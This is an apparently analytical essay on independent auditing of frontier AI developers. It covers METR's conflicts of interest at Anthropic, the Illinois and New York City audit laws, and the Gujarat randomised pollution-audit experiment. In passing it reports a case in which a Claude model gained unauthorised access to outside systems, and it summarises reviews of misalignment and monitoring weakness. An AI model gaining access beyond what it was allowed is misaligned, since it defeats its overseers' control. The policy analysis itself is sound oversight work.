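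The White House wanted the industry to find ways to police itself, which left open who would check its models. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models, and a former Trump adviser proposed the programmer John Carmack. Established contractors such as Booz Allen also evaluate AI for clients. These candidates may have fewer ties to the AI safety movement, but a developer gains when a rival's model gets a bad result, and a contractor may want more business from the company it judges.

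Anthropic went ahead, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) on October 15 that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. It was also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the team's six evaluators have company equipment and workspace, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto the publication of METR's findings, but it can require METR to redact material in certain categories, and it decides what falls within them.

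### Friends, spouses and a shared office

Much of the evidence about METR's social ties comes from METR itself. It disclosed, in a passage Gyges quotes, that some of its staff had "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. It also worked from Constellation, a research centre that hosted some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she audited would generally have a conflict of interest, and thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic under the same standard.

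One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who founded the organisation where METR began and recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson told Curi that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. This answers the charge that he was on the board while METR was investigating OpenAI, but not the question of whether he was already discussing the post.

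Gyges also mentions Holden Karnofsky, whom METR thanked in some of its early work. Karnofsky used to run Coefficient Giving, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. This is a weaker tie, since the acknowledgement gives him no say in what METR publishes now.

AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small, and that people from frontier developers are well suited to judge what models can do. That is a good reason to consult these people, but they needn't decide the verdict. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes how two American heart associations handle the problem when they write medical guidelines. A panel member with a financial tie to an affected company may join the discussion but can't vote on the relevant recommendations. METR could adopt a similar rule for close personal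 ties, but with only about 35 employees it might struggle to find enough experts without them.

METR could deal with the shared office by moving. But embedding evaluators at Anthropic creates a similar problem, because they now spend their working days among its staff. Bank examiners also work beside the people they supervise, though the government employs the examiners.

### Staff who move between METR and developers

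According to Curi, an Anthropic employee recently left to join METR. Bak-Coleman found a researcher who had left OpenAI and then contributed to a METR report that covered OpenAI. METR completed the checklist in AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, for that report, but his recent job did not appear in it. The checklist covers only whether evaluators "simultaneously" work for the developer or a direct competitor. The journal PNAS asks its authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

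People who leave a developer may keep friends and loyalties there, but they no longer depend on it for a salary. People who hope to be hired by a developer have more reason to please it. Bak-Coleman reports that one evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job. The checklist's answer on simultaneous employment was still "No", which was accurate but did not reveal the job talks.

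METR itself disclosed the job talks. Under its conflict of interest policy, it tries to reduce conflicts where possible and discloses any that remain in the relevant report. Readers can then allow for the conflict, but they can't know what the evaluator would have concluded without the prospect of a job. METR could have kept anyone discussing a job with Anthropic off the assessment, but it would have lost that person's expertise.

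Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts and publish the result. This would be fairly cheap, and METR would no longer be the only judge of which conflicts mattered. A reviewer could also check whether the policy covers recent employers and job offers, which AEF-1 leaves out.

### Donors who hold Anthropic shares

Bass argued that METR depends on donors who hold Anthropic shares, though his claim that it was "on Anthropic's payroll" is not literally true. He estimated that Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, held more than $7.7 billion of Anthropic stock, up from $500 million about 16 months earlier. If Anthropic failed, he argued, many of METR's funders would fail with it, so METR could not risk harming the company.

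METR's incomplete list of donors names neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving, but Gyges points out that METR's recent funding included $10 million from a programme at RAND that Coefficient had funded. Gyges suspects that the donors expected METR to receive the money, but admits this is impossible to prove.

Even if the suspicion is right, METR has other donors. Its *Updates* page reports about $71 million in commitments raised in the six months to mid-August 2026. If the $10 million was part of that total, it made up about 14 percent. Losing it would hurt METR, but METR could probably survive. The objection still has some force because the total does not show how many of the other donors also own AI shares.

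Gyges also objects to METR's free use of developers' models and puts its value at millions of dollars. Without it, METR would have to raise more money or do less research.

Accenture has a more direct financial conflict, because Anthropic pays it to embed evaluators. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better.

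### Six evaluators and 481 million transcripts

Gyges argues that METR would be too small to check Anthropic even if its staff were entirely independent. Anthropic employs thousands of people, and only some of METR's 35 or so work on evaluations. The volume of records is also a problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes scanning about 481 million transcripts of its models' work for signs that they had reached the internet. The company then had its own model, Claude, review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. A team of six can read only a sample of that many records and must rely on automated searches for the rest.

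Even so, METR's involvement helped Anthropic find an incident it had missed. In August, while assembling records for METR, Anthropic discovered a set of transcripts that its earlier scan had overlooked. They included a fourth case in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Anthropic might have found the case anyway, but preparing records for an outsider gave its staff a reason to look again.

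### Access that Anthropic can withdraw

Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government supervisor. METR might therefore soften a report to protect its access, even if nobody at Anthropic ever threatened to withdraw it. Gyges argues that the company could have signed an agreement giving an auditor enforceable powers beyond the right to publish.

METR has some protection. Anthropic announced the arrangement publicly and would be embarrassed if it expelled METR after a harsh report, though sharing fewer records next time would attract less notice. METR also works with other developers, so losing one would not end its work. But from March to early November 2026, its *Updates* page lists eight reviews or tests of a developer's models, risk reports or monitoring, and six of them concerned Anthropic. If METR lost Anthropic, it would lose a large part of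 this kind of work.

More donations would not change this. Henry Papadatos, who runs the AI safety organisation SaferAI, told Curi that what companies were doing on transparency was good but "only based on their goodwill". According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aims to set out by December 15, 2026, what governments could do to help. The proposal is meant to cover who funds embedded evaluators, what they can see and how they stay independent.

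### Who should have to prove what

Some people who fear that advanced AI could cause human extinction object to evaluation itself. They think a company should have to prove that something so dangerous is safe before doing it, whereas evaluators let development continue unless someone shows that a particular model is dangerous. Evaluators admit that they can't certify a model as safe, but politicians may treat a report of no serious danger as permission to continue. These critics conclude that even a perfectly independent METR would be doing the wrong job and would draw money and talent away from campaigns for strict laws.

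Leicht also worries that when evaluators publish alarming results and the company releases the model anyway, the public gets used to ignoring such results. If no disaster follows, opponents of regulation can say that the evaluators raised a false alarm.

Defenders answer that advocates have to persuade legislators to restrict an industry whether or not evaluators exist. Tested methods and experienced staff make a strict law easier to write, because officials can require companies to use them. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports also shift some of the burden of proof back to the company, which has to argue that the danger is low while METR judges its case. But Anthropic can continue even if METR finds the case inadequate, so the critics are right that a review cannot replace a law.

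### A critical review that agreed with Anthropic

METR published one such review on October 20, five days after the embedding announcement. It concerned misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the company's models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that the company's safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment.

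In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low as of July. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, rather than to Anthropic's training or its safeguards against misbehaviour. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

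This last point is good evidence of independence, because the reviewers told the public that material it had not seen made Anthropic look worse. METR had agreed to the work before the new terms, so Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, Anthropic removed nothing, and they changed no conclusions after receiving its comments.

But the review did not test what METR would do if it disagreed with the main conclusion. An evaluator that wanted to stay on good terms with Anthropic could also have criticised its reasoning while accepting that the risk was low. A reader can estimate how much the review should count with a standard rule of probability:

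new odds = old odds × P(review if independent) ÷ P(review if deferential)

Suppose a reader thinks METR is equally likely to be independent or deferential. She expects an independent evaluator to publish a review like this 90 percent of the time and a deferential one 45 percent of the time. The review should then raise her odds that METR is independent from 1:1 to 2:1, or about 67 percent. A finding that the risk was high would be much stronger evidence of independence, since a deferential evaluator would rarely publish one.

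METR could also be independent and still be wrong. The reviewers called their work "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They were not confident that their methods would detect a higher risk. METR's agreement will count for less as models become more capable, because it rested mainly on the models' limited abilities.

### More access and less public evidence

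METR disagreed with Anthropic on a more consequential point in November. Anthropic's policy includes an early warning threshold for the automation of AI research, which could speed up AI development. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed this threshold by July. Anthropic set the threshold itself, so it can't easily dismiss the disagreement as a quarrel about wording.

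METR had much more access for this work, but readers could see less of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, disclosed that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

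Cotra had argued in September that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that outside scientists could judge them too, though she accepted that redactions would sometimes prevent this. In the November assessment, redactions covered much of the most important evidence, and METR acknowledged that a lot of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore had to trust METR's judgement on an assessment during which one of its evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic.

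## Laws that require AI audits: New York City and Illinois

METR depends on Anthropic's goodwill for access, but a legislature can order companies to hire an auditor and open their records. New York City was the first jurisdiction to require audits of commercial algorithms, but few employers have published an audit. Illinois has since passed an audit law for frontier developers.

### New York City's hiring software law

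Many employers use software to score or rank job applicants. Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires an employer that relies on such a tool to hire an independent auditor every year, post the results on its website and notify applicants. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races:

impact ratio = selection rate for a group ÷ selection rate for the most selected group

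If a tool advances 50 percent of men and 35 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. Under a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination and calls for a closer look. The city sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.7 has complied.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers with openings in the city at the time, only 14 had posted an audit. Most of the employers in the sample were ones that hire Cornell graduates, so the results may not apply to shops or warehouses. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every public audit report they knew of by early November 2024, 44 in all, and found audits for about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies.

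These figures do not show how many employers broke the law. The law applies only to tools that replace human judgement or "substantially assist" it, for example when the employer gives the tool's score more weight than any other criterion. Each employer decides whether its own tools meet this test, so two employers with identical software can reach different answers. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is evading the law, uses no such software or believes it is exempt. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this situation. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

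Maryland had better results when it required hospitals to have ethics committees. Most had one within two years, and a hospital could hardly decide that the law didn't apply to it.

New York employers also had a reason to hide bad results. The city can fine them up to $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, but a discrimination lawsuit that relied on a published audit could cost far more. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the posted audits were below 0.8, yet people in the audit industry told interviewers that many hiring tools fall below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. HMOs with low scores had also kept them private, but they were allowed to.

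The city's consumer and worker protection department relied on complaints to enforce the law. In an audit published in December 2025, the State Comptroller called this enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, and 75 percent of the calls never reached the department. The department had found one problem in the posted audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. The department did not use its enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office, though both were available. It has agreed to make most of the changes the Comptroller recommended.

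Weak enforcement affects the quality of audits as well as their number. If officials can't tell a careful audit from a careless one, employers have little reason to pay for a careful one.

### What Illinois requires

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Illinois was the first state to require independent audits, though California and New York had already imposed safety and reporting duties on large AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). New York's legislature had passed a similar audit requirement, but it was dropped during months of negotiation with heavy industry involvement, according to *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill.

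Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The computing total includes fine-tuning and other training after the main run.

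From 2028, each such company must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model acting without human oversight, or a model that escapes control. The company must describe, among other things, how it decides that a model is dangerous, how it protects the model's weights and how it manages risks from models it uses internally.

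From January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, the company must also hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with these rules. The company chooses its own danger thresholds and safeguards. The auditor checks whether the company did what it promised, but does not have to test any models. Because a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, it has a reason to make its promises modest and vague.

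**Independence.** A company may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. It may pay the auditor, but not on terms that depend on the result. The act does not define "financial interest", and several existing evaluators would need to know what it covers. Epoch AI holds AI shares, Apollo Research sells monitoring software that developers might buy, and METR gets free use of developers' models. Personal ties do not disqualify an auditor, but the report must list any conflicts of interest held by the people who worked on it. That rule should cover an evaluator who is discussing a job with the company.

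**Access.** The auditor must receive "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the act. The company can make auditors read these materials on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking. Internal documents clearly count as materials, but it is less clear whether the company must provide models to test or staff to interview. Brundage and colleagues expect staff interviews at AAL-2 and above.

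The lead auditor signs a report stating whether the company has "substantially complied". The report must also describe any material deviations, assess the company's internal controls and explain the auditor's methods. Within 30 days of receiving it, the company must publish a high-level summary and a copy of the report. The company may redact the copy to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must explain the redactions as far as those concerns allow. Anthropic could therefore still withhold much of the same kind of evidence it redacted from METR's November assessment.

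State officials may not see much more than the public does, because the act gives them access to the report "with redactions". But another clause exempts any unredacted copy they hold from public records requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to have one sometimes.

**Penalties.** The state can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the Attorney General can sue. A first fine would cost about as much as an AAL-2 audit, so a company that feared the findings could skip the audit once at little extra expense. Bad publicity is probably the stronger deterrent. From January 2027, large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency, which will publish a list of those that have filed. Anyone can check whether each company on the list has posted an audit. New York City has no such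 list. But a company missing from the Illinois list may have trained no model above 10^26 operations, which outsiders would find hard to verify.

### Generally accepted by whom?

The act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In accounting, those standards are established rules for how an auditor plans the work, gathers evidence and reports. AI auditing has no settled equivalent of these rules, or of the separate rules for how a company should present its accounts.

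Opponents made this their main argument. NetChoice (2026), a technology trade association, told legislators that the bill mandated "nonexistent infrastructure" on an unrealistic timeline. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, wrote that the act "describes a profession that does not exist". The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights considers the objection weak because developers, regulators and auditors have until 2028 to prepare. That is a fair answer on timing, but the act doesn't specify who should write the standards, and it doesn't create a system for licensing auditors.

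Auditors could adapt the methods of accountants, who keep evidence for each conclusion and check samples of a company's records. These methods would work well for checking whether a company ran the tests it promised before releasing a model, but they would not help an auditor judge whether a test of the model's willingness or ability to help with biological weapons was any good. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), it is still "notoriously difficult" to design evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

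Auditors could instead use standards from the AI field itself, such as AEF-1 or the assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed. These address the right questions, but they are hard to call generally accepted, because they are very new and evaluators had a large part in writing them. Auditors may not learn whether these standards are good enough until the Attorney General challenges an audit in court.

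Adapting accounting methods would favour large accounting and consulting firms. The act requires an auditor to have experience "employing or contracting with" experts in the safety of frontier models, so a firm with no history in AI could qualify by hiring some. The Transparency Coalition, in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, expects AI auditors to act like financial accounting firms. METR takes no money from AI companies, so it would have to audit them with donors' money or change its policy. AVERI conducts no audits. The law could therefore create an auditing profession that includes few of the organisations that donors have funded.

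### Europe, California and Washington

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, deals with the shortage of evaluators differently. Developers sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent outsiders evaluate models that could pose systemic risks. They can skip this evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they have made a reasonable search and found nobody suitable.

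Illinois makes no exception for a company that can't find an auditor. This puts more pressure on the market to produce auditors, but a company in a hurry may accept a poor one. European evaluators test a model, whereas Illinois auditors check a company's conduct, so a developer that operates in both places may need both.

Proposed laws in California would add to the demand for AI audits. In June 2026 two state legislators said they were amending their bills to set common standards for independent assessments of AI, according to MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026). Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) also listed bills on companion chatbots, under which independent auditors would report to the state on child safety. Those audits would suit specialists in child protection better than groups that study whether a model can escape control.

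*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for federal AI legislation. They include testing, auditing and embedded evaluators, according to the summary in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Embedding evaluators would go further than the Illinois audit, which could consist of a few weeks' reading once a year. The Illinois act allows a developer to follow a federal law or guidance document instead if it requires equivalent audits and incident reports and the state has approved it as a substitute.

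### How much would the audits be worth?

A rough estimate of the Illinois market needs only two numbers:

annual market = companies that need an audit × average price of an audit

Nobody has published an official count of these companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta probably qualify, and a few others, such as Microsoft, Amazon or a large Chinese developer, might. The table's range of four to ten companies is an assumption. The prices are also assumptions, loosely based on cost estimates by Brundage and colleagues. The low price is within their range for AAL-1, the middle price matches AAL-2, and the high price is closer to AAL-3, which is more than the act appears to require.

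| Case | Companies | Price per audit | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 | $500,000 | $2 million |
| Middle | 7 | $1 million | $7 million |
| High | 10 | $3 million | $30 million |

AVERI plans a budget of $6.5 million a year for 14 staff, so the middle case would pay for roughly one organisation of that size. If METR's 35 or so employees cost as much per head as AVERI's, METR would need about $16 million a year, which only the high case would cover. The low case is less than the $2.9 million that Redwood Research spent in 2024. Coefficient Giving's October grant to Epoch AI was $22.7 million, more than three times the middle estimate for the whole market.

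The number of clients is the main limit. NCQA could support itself on fees because it had hundreds of health plans to charge. Similar laws in other states might add little fee income, because an auditor could reuse most of the work. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the definitions and requirements in California, New York and Illinois as nearly identical, apart from the audit. If California and New York also required an audit, a developer could probably send all three states much the same report.

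The demand these laws create could therefore support one or two specialist firms, or a small department in a large accounting firm, but donors would still have to pay for most of the field. Evaluators would also need other money for research into better tests, since a developer that wants a compliance report has no reason to fund it.

### Capable models below the threshold

The number of clients could also shrink. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said many used far fewer, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

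Counting the later stages of training would not bring these models back within the law, because Anthropic's figure already includes those stages, as backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. A commenter replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more. If even one model exceeded the threshold, Anthropic still needs an audit. But its framework has to apply only to models above the threshold, so an auditor might have no duty to examine how the company handled the others, even if they were almost as capable.

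A company that never trained a model above the threshold would be exempt from the audit, however capable its models were. If four of the seven companies in the middle case stayed below the threshold, the market would fall from $7 million to $3 million a year.

The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. This lower threshold covers more of the efficient models, but also many that are no longer near the frontier. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU threshold by the end of 2028.

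Legislators could try to measure capability directly. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses one candidate, pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. It doesn't account for the reinforcement learning that follows, when models learn much of their skill at science and coding. A broader test would track danger more closely than a count of operations does, but if developers ran it themselves, they would decide whether the law covered them, as New York's employers do.

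## Who pays the auditor: an experiment in Gujarat and the proposals for AI

Illinois bars auditors who have a financial interest in a developer, but the developer still chooses and pays its auditor and decides whether to rehire it. A federal agreement works in much the same way. In September 2026 six companies signed the White House's "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", a voluntary plan that focuses on independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The signatories have since agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, but Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

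Economists tested what happened when factories in the Indian state of Gujarat could no longer choose the auditors who measured their pollution.

### Pollution audits that factories bought

In 1995 farmers sued the Gujarat government for failing to stop the dumping of industrial waste into an irrigation canal. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) recounts that the Gujarat High Court responded by ordering outside audits of polluting plants. Each plant hired and paid an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the plant's emissions and reported to the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

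*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes several safeguards that the court had added. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a certificate that the regulator renewed every two years. They could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify anyone who filed false reports.

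These rules did not stop plants from buying favourable reports. Auditors and plant managers told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. Plants under the old system paid about $480 on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about $800, so some auditors probably skipped some or all of the measurements.

Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) warns of similar price competition in AI and argues that the White House agreement needs rules to keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. An auditor has a commercial interest in making this argument, but the prices in Gujarat support it.

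### Assigned auditors and repeat checks

The experiment covered all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that needed this kind of audit. Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned 233 of them to new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor. They paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a modest profit, from a central pool they had raised. Engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.

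In the second year the researchers also paid auditors for accuracy. For each pollutant they calculated:

error = (auditor's reading − repeat reading) ÷ standard deviation of the repeat readings

They ranked the auditors by their average error across pollutants. The most accurate half received about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700, so the average fee stayed the same.

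Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old rules, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with the colleges' measurements under both systems.

### Fewer false reports and less pollution

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for particulates, the fine dust in boiler smoke, but the colleges found that only 41 percent did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit, where a plant complies without looking unusually clean.

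| Particulate readings at 75 to 100 percent of the legal limit | Auditors' reports | Repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 73% | 19% |
| New rules | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut that to about 5 percent, a fall of roughly 80 percent. As the table shows, some auditors still reported too many readings just below the limit.

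Many audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more violations when the plant had not hired them. The improvement therefore didn't come simply from better firms joining the new system.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules were also polluting less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28 percent. The size of the effect is uncertain because it depends partly on a few plants under the old rules with extremely high readings. When the researchers capped the most extreme values, the estimated reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

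Nearly all the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues explain this by how the regulator punished violations, which gave the dirtiest plants the most reason to expect action on an honest report. When a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, the regulator usually threatened closure or cut off its power. It rarely did either to a plant that was only slightly over.

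### Why the parts are hard to separate

The researchers can't say how much each part of the new system contributed, because every plant under the new rules got all the parts together and the sample was too small to test them separately.

The parts also depended on each other. Without repeat checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings or accept a bribe from the plant. If plants could still choose their auditors, those known to be lenient would keep winning business. If the fee were below the cost of an audit, even a randomly assigned auditor would have reason to skip the measurements.

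Some separate evidence supports the bonus. When it began, auditors reported about a quarter of a standard deviation more pollution at plants under the new rules. But it began for all those plants at the same time, so something else could have caused the increase.

Italy provides a closer test of random assignment alone. Until 2011, Italian mayors appointed the auditors who checked their towns' accounts. The national government then began assigning auditors at random. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, found that towns ran larger surpluses and repaid more debt after the change. The effects were largest where auditors had been most at risk of capture by the mayor, and they also grew with the auditors' expertise. She measured towns' finances rather than the accuracy of audit reports, but her results suggest that random assignment can work without the other Gujarat reforms, and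 that it works best when the auditors know the subject.

Gujarat kept only part of the package. The regulator's leaders approved it in 2012 but needed the High Court's consent, which came in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, so neither auditors nor officials can influence the choice, and plants pay a fixed fee. By 2019 the regulator still had not introduced the repeat visits. 3ie, which supported the experiment, suggests that a lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, may explain the delay. Regulators in two other states consulted on the system but didn't adopt it. Nobody seems to have measured whether the reduced version works as well as the original.

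### Accountants after Enron

American financial auditors went through a similar failure but still had clients who could choose their auditors. The federal securities laws of 1933 and 1934 created lasting demand for auditors' work by requiring companies that sold shares to the public to have independent accountants check their accounts. Fathom, which promotes independent verification of AI, writes in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that investors had no standard way to verify companies' financial claims before these laws.

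Guaranteed demand did not keep the auditors independent. Arthur Andersen earned millions of dollars in consulting fees from Enron while auditing it. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) write in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that the firm overlooked signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client.

In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a private non-profit that decides who may audit listed companies, investigates auditors and fines them. Congress also restricted the other services auditors can sell to the companies they audit. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it. Companies still choose and pay their auditors.

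AI evaluators have proposed rules much like the restriction on other services. In September 2026 more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Under its terms, evaluators who work inside a developer should have no other significant business with it and should accept no payment that depends on their findings. Apollo Research might break the first rule if a developer it was evaluating bought a lot of its monitoring software. The second rule still allows the developer to pay a flat fee, and in Gujarat the wish to be hired again was enough to give auditors a reason to please a client.

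### A fund, a clearinghouse and licensed verifiers

Koivula and Tlaie want developers to pay into a common fund. An independent non-profit would run the fund and use it to choose and pay the assessors. Each company would contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, and donors could add to the fund. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, would bring the founding members together and provide the initial money.

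The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors and assign them to developers. Developers that opted in would pay a fee to support it.

Fathom favours licensing private organisations to verify AI systems. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* presents independent verification as a way to combine public accountability with private technical skill. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* calls for accreditation, rules on independence, common standards and clear legal liability, but does not say who would pay the verifiers or assign them to companies.

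| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the auditor | Who approves auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | Plant | Plant | Regulator |
| Gujarat since 2015 | Plant, at a fixed fee | Software, at random | Regulator |
| Illinois | Developer | Developer | No licensing system |
| Koivula and Tlaie | Developers through a fund, perhaps donors | The fund | The fund at first, accreditation bodies later |
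| Federation of American Scientists | Developers that opt in | Federal clearinghouse | Federal clearinghouse |
| Fathom | Left open | Left open | A licensing or accrediting body |

The experiment suggests that licences alone are not enough to keep auditors honest, since Gujarat's auditors held certificates and still filed false reports when the plants hired them. A licence could keep out incompetent verifiers, which is useful because buyers struggle to recognise them. Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, told Fathom that clients "can't really tell who's legitimate". But if developers could choose among licensed verifiers, the lenient ones would still have an advantage.

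Rotation has the same weakness. Koivula and Tlaie propose replacing a company's assessor after a set period, as Gujarat did after three years. In Gujarat the plant picked the replacement, so an auditor had no reason to fear that an honest successor would expose problems in its work. Rotation should work better under their plan, because the fund would choose the next assessor.

The fund and the clearinghouse both take the choice of auditor away from the developer, and the experiment supports this. It gives less support to letting a committee or an official choose, since a developer could lobby them. The Federation itself argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence, which is also a reason to worry about a federal clearinghouse. A public random draw among qualified auditors would protect the assignment from both developers and politicians.

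The fund could also raise far more money than the Illinois law is likely to generate in audit fees. Koivula and Tlaie estimate that each company would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million a year, so seven companies would provide $70 million to $350 million. But if six paid $10 million and the seventh paid $50 million, the seventh would supply about 45 percent of the total. That would give it far more leverage over the fund than any one company has over the Marine Stewardship Council, whose logo fees come from many sellers.

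Koivula and Tlaie base their model on the boiler inspection association that German industrialists founded after a fatal explosion at a brewery in 1865. Those owners had a strong reason to keep paying, because an explosion would wreck their own premises. If a developer withdraws from an AI fund, however, outsiders may bear most of the harm.

Assigning auditors also does not bring in companies that would rather avoid an audit. Eligible plants in Gujarat were required to submit a report, but about 30 percent of the plants submitted none in a given year, and the new rules made no clear difference to that share. An opt-in clearinghouse would have even less power over an unwilling developer.

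### Few auditors to draw from

Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second. Far fewer organisations can examine a frontier model, and conflicts of interest would shorten the list further. Suppose eight are qualified, but three have business or close personal ties with a particular developer and two others are fully booked. That leaves three in the draw, and the developer can try to stay on good terms with all of them.

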